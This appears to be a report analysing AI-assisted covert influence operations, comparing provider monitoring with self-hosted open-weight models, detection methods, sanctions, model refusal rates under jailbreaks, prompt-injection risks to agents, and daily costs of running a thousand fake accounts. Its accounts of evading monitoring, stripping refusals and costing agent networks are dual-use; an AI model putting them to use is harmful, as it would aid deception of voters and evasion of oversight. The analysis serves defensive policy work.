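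None of Anthropic's nine cases involves an operator who moved to an open-weight model after a ban. That is weak evidence that such moves are rare, because a company that closes an account usually can't see what its owner does next. The operator might give up, register again, go to a competitor or download a model. Companies can partly solve this by sharing information, at least when the operator's next model is also hosted. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about operators who had returned to ChatGPT, presumably after an earlier ban.

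### Two halves of the Burke Institute

In August 2026, OpenAI and Meta published accounts of the same Russian operation within two days of each other. The operation centred on the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that claimed to be based in Israel and ranked countries on an invented "sovereignty" index favourable to Russia.

OpenAI found the campaign through social media posts. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says that the operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English and told the model to remove any clues that they were Russian. Investigators found the results on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. One operator also had ChatGPT draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States and other countries, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity.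 Only some of the channels mentioned the institute, so readers of the others would have had little reason to connect them with it.

The articles on the institute's website hadn't come from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had to examine them as any other reader would. It checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. In one case, the site had credited an Australian food scientist with a paper on migration.

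Meta found its part of the network after reviewing information from OpenAI. It could see the accounts and who had paid to promote them. On Instagram, the operators had invented analysts and former government employees, with AI-generated profile photos and videos of them speaking to the camera. OpenAI says the operators used ChatGPT only for isolated promotional posts, so they probably made the videos with another tool.

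| | What OpenAI reported | What Meta reported |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of Russian origin | Prompts in Russian, VPN connections, instructions to hide linguistic clues | Links to actors in Russia, details not disclosed |
| Accounts | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts, number not disclosed | 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts |
| Content | Posts and comments on five platforms, logos for Telegram channels | Invented experts with AI-generated photos and videos |
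| Spending | Not disclosed | About $6,400 on advertisements, mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales |
| Audience | Low views on typical posts; generally 10,000–20,000 followers for each Telegram channel | About 200 accounts followed the Pages and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts |

The part of the operation on Meta's platforms had so few followers that it could easily have passed for a failed start-up's marketing. OpenAI had the instructions that explained it but couldn't remove a Facebook Page. Most of the known audience was on Telegram, which neither company controls. The combined evidence didn't show who was in charge. Neither company named an organisation in Russia, and OpenAI couldn't determine how the operators were connected to a handful of apparently real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

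In some operations the hosted model writes hardly any of the propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research centre. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that the operators mainly used ChatGPT for reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign content. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of the centre's published material seemed to be original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. Checking that research for AI-written text would have revealed little.

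### What do the companies miss, and what do they read?

Published cases don't show what share of influence operations the companies catch. Anthropic describes its examples as the "most notable and novel" it has found, so they aren't a representative sample even of the operations it knows about. Calculating the share would also require the number of operations it missed, which nobody knows. A company could estimate the share by paying outsiders to run harmless mock campaigns and counting how many its systems flag. Neither Anthropic's nine cases nor OpenAI's reports on influence operations include such an estimate.

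Anthropic attributes seven of the nine cases to its own detections and investigations and the other two to tips. The tip about the Kenyan case came from OpenAI. The other came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and concerned an operator who used Claude to produce pro-Russian content for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic might have found both eventually, but outsiders alerted it to two of the operations it considered among the most notable, including the one with the highest reach rating it gave, Category Four.

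"Early" detection can come quite late in an operation's work. Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network before it could build an authentic audience. This seems true, since most of the network's articles attracted little engagement, but by then it had published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages. We can't tell from this case whether the ban stopped the network just in time or its sites were just bad at attracting readers.

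Conversation records are much stronger evidence of what operators wanted than of what they achieved. An Istanbul company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, and its dashboard attributed millions of views of one senior official's account to the fake accounts, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. Reports by the Russian operators in Latin America are also hard to rely on, because staff have good reason to exaggerate to a superior. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI put their operation in Category Five, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted. Confidence in that rating should depend on how well news coverage and other outside evidence confirm the operators' reports.

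The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's June report covers foreign attacks on American data centres and on OpenAI itself, and uses them to argue for what the company calls "democratic AI". Its findings may still be right, and it says plainly that the campaigns gained little attention. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish and holds the evidence, so critics of data centres might reasonably want someone else to check it.

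Provider monitoring also means that a company examines what its customers write in private, and sometimes what people who aren't customers write. In one of the nine cases, Anthropic found that operators linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, had cloned a real activist's Telegram account. They used Claude to study about 8,400 of his posts, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. The network analysed roughly 52,000 archived messages and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Those people apparently didn't know that they were talking to an AI-assisted account, or that an American company was processing what they wrote.

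Stopping the impersonation surely helped the people targeted, since a file on an Iranian dissident is dangerous in the wrong hands. But to investigate, Anthropic's staff must have looked at some of the same sensitive material. Its account of the influence cases doesn't include how many conversations by uninvolved users they opened, or how often a suspicion turned out to be wrong. The extent of the intrusion on users' privacy is hard to judge without those numbers. Many law-abiding users would rather avoid such monitoring altogether, and a law firm might self-host a model just to protect its clients' secrets.

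## What does an operator escape by running the model itself, and what stays visible?

An operator that runs a downloaded model on its own machines sends no prompts to an AI company, so no AI company can read its plans, cut off its agents or warn a social network about it. But its fake accounts still have to connect to Instagram or X, and it still has to pay for computers, proxies and often the accounts themselves. Other companies keep records of these connections and purchases, whichever model wrote the posts.

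### Four ways to use the same model

An operator can use a DeepSeek model on their own hardware, on a rented machine, through an inference provider or through DeepSeek's own API. The weights can be identical in all four cases, so you can't tell from the finished comments which one the operator used.

| Route | Who can see the requests | Who can cut off access | Which government can compel records |
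|---|---|---|---|
| Owned hardware | Only the operator | No company; police could seize the machine | The one where the machine stands |
| Rented cloud machine | The operator; the cloud company sees the customer's account, payments and connections but doesn't normally read the prompts | The cloud company | Those of the countries where the cloud company is based or keeps the machine |
| Independent inference provider | The provider, which may or may not store them | The provider | That of the provider's country, and possibly of the country where its servers are |
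| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer | For DeepSeek, China |

A cloud company rents out computers in its data centres, usually by the hour. It knows who pays and how long the machines run, but the customer's own software handles the prompts. The company could still copy a machine's disk if a court ordered it to. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, can require American providers to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad, for example on a machine rented out in Frankfurt.

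An inference provider receives all its customers' prompts, just as OpenAI receives those of ChatGPT users, but it doesn't necessarily check them for misuse. Some providers promise to delete prompts immediately. Many legitimate customers want this, but deletion leaves investigators with little to find.

Using DeepSeek therefore doesn't necessarily mean self-hosting. The Jerusalem Post quotes Sellek as speaking of "our work with DeepSeek", which could describe any of the four routes. If IntelEye used DeepSeek's API, DeepSeek may have a record of how an Israeli company ran fake accounts before an Israeli election, and Chinese authorities could demand it. If IntelEye rented a machine in Europe, a European court could find out who paid for it.

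DeepSeek's API would have hidden the Chinese state-backed campaign almost as well as self-hosting. Only Chinese authorities could have compelled the company to hand over the prompts, and they were presumably on the operator's side. An Iranian operator using the same API would have had to trust the Chinese government with its plans. Operators can avoid OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigators without hosting a model, as long as the company they use doesn't look for influence operations or doesn't tell anyone about them.

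Some operators host their own models, and the best-documented case is Russian. In December 2024, the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* described a server that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow organisation, had built for its generative AI tools. CGE wanted to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block its activity. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped pay for the server, the rent of the apartment that housed it, and a network of at least 100 websites.

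### What investigators lose without a host

Conversation logs are probably the biggest loss for investigators. In Anthropic's Iranian case, the logs contained the intelligence bulletin and the instruction to disguise its origin. With a self-hosted model, both would stay on the operator's disk. They may well survive there, since agent software has to store what each persona has said to keep the persona consistent. But police or hackers would have to identify the operator before looking for the disk, whereas Anthropic's investigators started with the conversations and used them to identify the operator.

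Escaping account bans gives an operator only a limited advantage, because operators like those of Storm-2035 can come back after a ban. A ban mainly forces them to spend time and money on new accounts. An operator with its own copy of a model saves that time and money, and avoids the risk of losing its agents in the middle of an election campaign.

A host can update its filters and detections for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did after the Bangladeshi case, but a developer can't change a model that an operator has already downloaded. If DeepSeek trained its next version to refuse requests for fake profiles, operators could keep using the old one. Operators can also remove the refusals trained into a model whose weights they hold.

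When an operator runs the model itself, social media companies lose early warnings from AI companies. Meta says how it found four of the nine influence networks in its August case studies. It found three through its own investigations and the fourth, the fake Burke Institute, after reviewing information from OpenAI. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that Meta can find networks without an AI company's help.

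Meta itself found three of the networks, including the Iranian one aimed at the United States. If agents on a Chinese model ran that network, Meta caught an agent-run campaign without information from the model's host. But the network already had a large Instagram following by then, so an earlier tip could still have helped.

Self-hosting also protects only the work done on the self-hosted model. OpenAI was able to read about the locally run models of Chinese law enforcement because some work was done on OpenAI's own hosted model. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) mentions a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to write articles. As long as operators also use American hosted models for some tasks, OpenAI and Anthropic can learn about operations that run mostly elsewhere.

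### How a self-hosted operation gave itself away

Researchers have already investigated a campaign that apparently ran on a server like CGE's. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a network of fake news sites that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs with support from CGE and the GRU. The security company concluded that the network very likely generated its articles with self-hosted versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 that lacked the original refusals.

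Some of the evidence was in the articles, one of which included a note from the model offering to rewrite the text within its "knowledge cutoff of January 2023". Recorded Future also found a login page for a common program for chatting with self-hosted models, on a domain linked to Dougan. The rest came from Dougan himself. He mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama at a round table in Moscow, and a French television interview showed a script on his screen that restarted a program for running models locally.

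The leftover text alone would have been weak evidence, because several models have similar cutoff dates and models often misstate their own. Recorded Future suspects that removing the refusals made the model worse at following instructions, which would explain why such notes ended up on the sites. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, so investigators can't rely on finding them in the 2026 campaigns. They also can't rely on the operator giving interviews.

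The websites left traces that had nothing to do with AI. Dougan's network registered 35 domains for American-looking news sites on one day, 29 January 2025, and almost certainly hosted them at a single IP address belonging to Akamai, an American company. At least 43 throwaway email addresses connected clusters of its French sites. Even with the model out of investigators' reach, Akamai probably had records of whoever rented the server.

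### Which traces do fake social media accounts leave?

Behavioural detection finds fake accounts by how they act and connect, regardless of what they write. It uses records that social networks already collect, so it doesn't depend on who hosts the model.

Someone has to register every fake account, usually with an email address or phone number. An operator can buy ready-made accounts, as IntelEye says it did, but Meta calls each handoff in such a supply chain "a seam we can target". For example, someone might open an account on a phone in Pakistan, leave it unused for a year and sell it. If the account then starts commenting on Israeli politics from a server in Tel Aviv, the change is suspicious even if the comments are perfect.

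The network address can be suspicious too. The Iranian network's proxy and hosting addresses hid its location in Iran, but a real graphic designer in Atlanta would usually connect through a home or mobile provider. Many honest people use VPNs, so a hosting company's address is useful only alongside other evidence. Operators also try to limit this kind of trace. Meta describes another Iranian network, aimed at African countries, that used proxies and clean devices so that its accounts would share as little infrastructure as possible.

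Timing gives away operators who do the same thing on many accounts at once. A Russian network aimed at Hungary created some of its Facebook Pages months in advance, filled them with legitimate news, and renamed the dormant Pages simultaneously just before launching its campaigns. Recorded Future found two influencers sharing a CopyCop story with identical text within 20 minutes of each other. Agents can vary the wording and spread posts over a day, so AI probably weakens this trace more than any other.

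Links between accounts are harder to hide, because the accounts exist to support each other. In a network like the Israeli one with the "Mother-Child" tactic, a model can make every comment sound different, but the same thousand accounts still comment on the same few profiles. An operator could hide these links by having each account act alone, but then the accounts would no longer boost anything.

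Money and paperwork can identify the people behind the accounts. The GRU's contribution to the rent linked CGE's server to the Russian intelligence agency. A company leaves even more records, because it has employees, clients and suppliers. NPR (2024) reported that researchers had connected a covert campaign to the Israeli firm STOIC through the source code of the campaign's websites, which they found on a public platform. The code referred to STOIC's domain and to a user whose name resembled that of a STOIC co-founder. STOIC did not respond to NPR, and an Israeli minister denied the alleged campaign.

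### Does behavioural detection still work against AI?

Meta concluded in August that behavioural detection approaches "remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations". It found the networks in its report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and links between accounts. All the networks used generative AI in some way, so good synthetic text and pictures weren't enough to hide them.

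But Meta can only report on the networks it found, so we don't know how many it missed. It hadn't yet seen criminals or propagandists use agents extensively, so its conclusion rests mostly on networks in which AI supplied the content. Crichton warns that agents can blend in with human users. If they become good at imitating how people browse, pause and lose interest, some of the behavioural signals Meta relies on will get weaker.

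Detecting a network also doesn't help if nobody removes it. Ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns* describes a Facebook page that an Iranian agent ran in the name of supporters of Naama Lazimi, a member of Israel's parliament. Lazimi repeatedly asked Meta to take the page down, but it was still active when the article appeared. The Israeli watchdog FakeReporter considered this a major failure by the platforms and the authorities.

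Meta expects the next phase of the contest to depend less on the quality of content than on "operational scale and adaptation speed". To see why speed matters, suppose a platform always takes 20 days to find and remove an operator's network, and the operator needs 60 days to build a new one. The operator is then active for 20 of every 80 days, or 25% of the time. If agents cut the rebuilding time to 5 days, the operator is active for 20 of every 25 days, or 80% of the time, even though the platform removes each network as quickly as before.

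This applies mainly to accounts that comment on other people's posts, because they don't need an audience of their own. The Iranian network would find it harder to start again, because agents can quickly open 31 new Instagram accounts but can't make tens of thousands of accounts follow them. IntelEye's campaign consisted mostly of comments, so it would be easier to rebuild, provided the company could get more working accounts.

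### Would customer checks have stopped any of the campaigns?

Governments could require companies that rent out computers to identify their customers, as banks must. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* summarises a US Commerce Department proposal for such a rule. American cloud infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes, and the department could restrict access for foreign customers who use the machines for malicious cyber activity. The proposal covers companies that rent out machines, so an inference provider that only sells a model's answers might fall outside it.

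A narrower requirement applies to some chips that US companies export to China. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the final recipient has to screen its customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that exporters have to list intended remote users in China and several other countries. The rule is mainly meant to keep the chips away from military and intelligence users. A state-backed Chinese influence operator might count as one, but it could use other chips.

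Customer checks might have affected the Iranian campaign through its proxies. If the network that Meta removed is the one the Times described, American or Canadian companies may have had its operators or a middleman as customers. The checks would have worked only if the operators rented from a company that the rule covered and couldn't present a convincing false identity. Checks by American companies would have had little effect on the Chinese campaign if it ran on machines in China.

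IntelEye would probably have passed an identity check. It is a registered company with named founders, and it could have told a cloud provider that it was researching bots, as it told the Times. For a customer like this, the provider would need to look at what the machines are doing as well as who is paying. The second Israeli company might also have passed. But if it ran the commenting network in Meta's report, the AI platform whose API it used could have noticed the stream of comments from invented people.

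Small models make these checks easier to avoid. The versions of Llama that Recorded Future thinks CopyCop probably used have 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters, to run 1,000 AI operators among 10,000 simulated users. Someone running a few dozen accounts could buy a suitable computer in a shop and never deal with a cloud company.

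Most of the burden would fall on honest customers. A student who wants to rent a graphics chip for an afternoon would have to show identification, and a small cloud company would need staff to check it. Thieves would want the stored documents, and a dissident would be in danger if a hostile government obtained them. If inference providers also had to read prompts, a hospital that chose its provider because the provider deletes prompts would lose that protection. Some customers would move to providers in countries without such rules.

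### What could the social networks do?

Social networks can make new accounts less useful with measures such as requiring a verified phone number or limiting how often an account can comment in its first weeks. These measures would have affected the campaigns most if agents opened the accounts themselves, as the officials describe. In Sellek's version of the IntelEye campaign, someone else opened the accounts earlier, so limits on new accounts would have affected the seller. The networks could still have checked the accounts again when they changed hands.

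Such limits would have done less against an operation as small as the Iranian one on Meta's platforms, because a few people with a few phones can verify 35 accounts by hand. Patient operators can also wait until the limits expire, as the Russian network did with the Pages it prepared months before Hungary's election. The limits might have affected the Chinese campaign's accounts, but we can't tell how much without knowing how many accounts there were or how old they were.

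Every limit on new accounts also affects real people who have just joined. Activists and refugees may not have a phone number they can safely give to a foreign company, and an account that suddenly becomes active from another country may belong to someone who moved. Researchers can compare such measures before trying them on the public by adding moderation or detection to the simulated platform in the TechLetters experiment and running the campaign again. Because the users are also simulated, the experiment can show how a measure changes what they see, but not how many real people it would wrongly lock out.

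Social networks and researchers can also share indicators. When an operation hosts its own model, the AI companies have little to contribute, so the social networks depend more on one another. Sharing could have helped against IntelEye, which had accounts on four social networks, according to the official in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*. If one of the four had recognised a batch of accounts from the same seller, the others could have searched for the same addresses and registration patterns. Sharing could also have helped against the Iranian network, or either of the other two, if it had accounts on other social networks.

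Shared indicators can also spread mistakes. If Meta wrongly lists somebody's account as part of an Iranian network, that person could lose accounts on several platforms and struggle to find out why. Network addresses are also reassigned to new customers, so a list that is accurate in March may identify the wrong people in June. When companies publish their indicators, operators can also learn from them which traces exposed them.

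### Sanctions and lawsuits

Governments can also sanction the organisations behind a campaign. The US Treasury blocked any property that CGE and its director, Valery Korovin, had in the United States, and generally prohibited Americans from dealing with them. On the same day it sanctioned the Cognitive Design Production Center, a subsidiary of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps that had planned operations to stir up tensions among American voters before the 2024 election. The Treasury could also sanction the operator of the 2026 Iranian campaign if officials know which organisation it was. But the Revolutionary Guards are already under US sanctions, so another designation might change little.

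The sanctions on CGE didn't visibly slow CopyCop. Less than nine months later, Recorded Future had counted over 300 new CopyCop websites in 2025. CGE had already built its server, and sanctions couldn't remove the model from it. The network might have grown faster without the sanctions, but nobody can measure that.

Sanctions on companies that rent out servers have a similar weakness, because those companies can continue through fronts or under new names. ITPro's *A major ransomware hosting provider just got hit US with sanctions* reports on US sanctions against Aeza Group, a Russian company that sold server access to ransomware gangs and Russian disinformation campaigns. A few months later, the United States and Britain had to sanction Hypercore, a British company that served as Aeza's front, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Meta has also seen some spyware companies reappear under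 new names and subsidiaries after sanctions or lawsuits.

The two Israeli companies would have more to lose than a state agency. A private firm needs a bank and foreign customers, and its employees want to keep travelling. A lawsuit by a social network could also force it to hand over documents about its clients, which in the second company's case could reveal who ordered the campaign.

IntelEye's case also shows the risk of punishing the wrong firm. Sanctions often rely on evidence that governments keep secret, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether the company was influencing an election or testing a model. Researchers who study bots sometimes need fake accounts, and they might stop this work if an unnamed official's claims alone could get them blacklisted.

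## Why would operators choose Chinese open-weight models?

Only one of the four operators has given a reason for using a Chinese model. In The Jerusalem Post, IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek says the company worked with DeepSeek to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* includes no explanation from the Iranian, Chinese or second Israeli operator, and the US officials don't suggest one. Anything else about motives is inference from what the models can do and how similar operators have behaved.

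Sellek's explanation doesn't easily apply to the other campaigns. An experiment on weak safeguards needs a model that has them, but someone running a real campaign mostly wants accounts that people believe. Two other reasons fit more of the evidence. Operators can run Chinese open-weight models where no American company is watching, and these are probably the most capable models they can run that way. Price and licence terms explain much less.

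### Monitoring and blocked access

The clearest evidence of why an operator would host its own model comes from Russia. According to the US Treasury, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise built its server to avoid foreign web hosts that would block its activity. An operator in Iran or Israel could easily worry that OpenAI and Anthropic would block it too.

Many operators still accept that risk. Three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude until Anthropic banned them. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* reports that the Iranian hacking group APT42 used Google's Gemini to develop malicious tools and invent personas for phishing. In October, OpenAI shut down another Iranian influence operation that used ChatGPT, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

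Cases of operators using monitored American models are easier to find than cases of operators running open-weight models themselves, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic report on the misuse of their own models, while nobody writes such reports about a DeepSeek model on a server in Tehran. The Iranian cases therefore show that monitoring doesn't deter everyone, but they don't show how many operators it has driven away.

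Downloading a model also gets around access blocks and payment problems. The Iranian institutions reached Claude with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, which is good enough for a few people writing manuals in a chat window. An operator running hundreds of agents through an API would also need a steady way to pay an American company, which sanctions make difficult for an Iranian institution. Recorded Future reports that sanctions and isolation have severely limited Iran's own AI development, so it has no obvious domestic substitute.

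None of this explains why IntelEye chose DeepSeek, because a Tel Aviv company can buy access to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini with a credit card.

### How capable are the Chinese models?

Operators who want to host a model themselves have to choose among open-weight ones, and by 2026 the best of these were probably Chinese.

The most systematic comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in its own technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI included tests whose questions aren't public and committed to its tests before seeing the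 results.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at that time, and about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Two of CAISI's tests come closest to measuring what an agent needs, because both require the model to use tools over many steps. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model fixes bugs in real software. In PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it rewrites a program in another programming language. Both tests are scored as percentages.

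| Model | Developer | Weights | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open | 75 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Open | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | Closed | 73 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed | 87 | 61 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed | 90 | 80 |

The best Chinese models were about level with OpenAI's small model and well behind its large one. On CAISI's combined scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of that size means that if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

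That gap probably matters little for fake accounts. Reading a post, staying in character and writing two sentences is much easier than rewriting a program. The hard parts are more likely to be sign-up checks and long-term planning. None of these tests measures how well a model runs an Instagram account. Sellek said IntelEye's agents weren't very successful, but he didn't blame the model.

American open-weight models are the more relevant comparison, since an operator could download those too. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, alongside OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Kimi solved 56% of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks, gpt-oss solved 43%, and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 55%.

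Chinese developers have kept a lead in model size since then. Using data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026) reports that in almost every month of 2026, the largest open model from a Chinese lab was bigger than anything an American lab had released. A larger model isn't necessarily better, though, and American developers also publish capable models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. An operator could have avoided Chinese models, perhaps with somewhat less capable agents.

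The newest test results can't explain the Iranian operators' choice, because their accounts were active in the first half of 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so the operators couldn't have used those weights in that period. They could have used GLM-5.2 only in the last two weeks of June.

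Some Chinese models have been easier to hijack than American ones, which is a risk for anyone running fake accounts. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. An influence agent reads strangers' posts, so someone who suspects it could try telling it to reveal its instructions. But CAISI could not hijack GLM-5.2 with publicly available attacks.

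### Did operators just take the most popular models?

People who pick whatever is popular on Hugging Face are now more likely to get a Chinese model than an American one. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts the American share at 36.5% from February 2025 to February 2026.

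Other counts also put Chinese models ahead, though by different margins. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* puts China's share of downloads of popular new models at 44.2% and the United States' at 27.9%. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026. All of these counts rely heavily on Hugging Face, so any flaw in its data would affect them all.

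More capable models aren't always more popular. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes most of the adoption of Chinese models to Alibaba's Qwen family and some to DeepSeek, and describes adoption of Z.ai's and Moonshot's models as quite limited. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own.

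Chinese models account for 41% of downloads. If four operators each picked a model at random, in proportion to downloads, all four would pick a Chinese model about 3% of the time (0.41⁴). So if the officials are right about all four campaigns, the operators appear to have strongly preferred Chinese models.

But downloads are a poor guide to the options these operators had, because they include small models that students and hobbyists try out. If Chinese developers made 80% of the open models good enough to run agents, four random picks would all be Chinese about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The 80% is only an illustration, but at that share, four Chinese picks would be weak evidence that operators preferred Chinese models.

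The four campaigns aren't a random sample, because they made the news partly for using Chinese models. A story about Chinese models would have left out an operator who built agents on gpt-oss or Google's Gemma over the same months, so we can't infer from these four how often operators in general choose Chinese models.

### Do Chinese models refuse less?

Some Chinese models, most clearly DeepSeek's, refuse much less than American ones. In 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, as a self-hosting operator would, instead of using DeepSeek's API.

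The testers sent overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST.

DeepSeek's newer model, V4 Pro, doesn't seem much harder to misuse than the previous one. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) got past its safeguards in 98–100% of attempts on topics such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the previous model worked on it without changes.

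Results for other Chinese developers are more mixed. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, first unaltered and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. But it never refused on 10 longer tasks that required a working attack on browser software and contained no openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

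The American models in these safeguard tests had their companies' classifiers switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals. The comparison is therefore unfair to Z.ai's training, but it reflects the choice operators have.

Not all Chinese models have weak refusals. Ubicloud, a cloud company, averaged several standard safety tests and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and the American open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra both scored within 1.4 points of Claude. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 15 points lower than Nemotron. So an operator who wanted a model that rarely refuses would have had a reason to choose DeepSeek, but not Chinese models in general.

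CAISI isn't a neutral party. President Trump instructed it in his AI plan to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as evidence that "American AI dominates". Still, Ubicloud and Struppek et al. found the same weakness in DeepSeek, and CAISI credited GLM-5.2 with better defences than other Chinese models.

A bigger problem is that these tests mostly cover cyberattacks, weapons and other serious crimes rather than influence operations. Almost any model would write a comment complaining about a senator's immigration policy, because the request looks harmless. Iranian and Chinese operators used ChatGPT to write such comments before OpenAI banned them. Refusals matter more when an operator openly describes the deception and asks for a plan.

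ChatGPT refused a request of that kind from the user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The plan against Japan's prime minister included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. According to CyberScoop, the group then likely used a different model to prepare the campaign.

This is the closest known case to an operator turning to a Chinese model because an American one refused. In one of the user's status reports, teams in the user's province said they had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The teams may also have been using those models before the refusal. The user claimed the province had 300 people working on such operations, and any of them could have written the plan without AI.

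Operators can strip the refusals from American open-weight models too, so choosing a model that refuses little mainly saves them that step. This may have been convenient for the campaigns, but operators skilled enough to build agents could probably have managed without it.

### What would a thousand accounts cost to run?

Suppose an operator has a thousand accounts, about as many as IntelEye had working, and each posts 20 comments a day. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model reads 1,500 tokens of instructions and context for each comment and writes 100, the accounts use 32 million tokens a day.

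The most recent prices that CAISI used in comparing open and closed models are from spring 2026. Through DeepSeek's API, V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens read and $3.48 per million written. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. With 30 million tokens read and 2 million written, the daily bills are:

- **DeepSeek V4 Pro:** 30 × $1.74 + 2 × $3.48 = $59.16
- **GPT-5.4 mini:** 30 × $0.75 + 2 × $4.50 = $31.50

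So the closed model would be cheaper, and either bill would be small for a company or a government agency.

An agent that operates a web browser needs far more tokens, because it has to read each page and decide what to do at every step. If a comment takes 50,000 tokens instead of 1,600, the thousand accounts use 1 billion tokens a day. Suppose the model reads 980 million of these tokens and writes 20 million.

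Much of this reading is repetition, because the agent's software resends the earlier steps to the model each time. Both companies heavily discount text that their servers have recently processed and stored, or "cached". DeepSeek charged $0.0145 per million cached tokens, and OpenAI charged $0.075.

| Daily use by 1,000 accounts | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million tokens, no caching | $59 | $32 |
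| 1 billion tokens, no caching | $1,775 | $825 |
| 1 billion tokens, 90% of reading cached | $253 | $230 |

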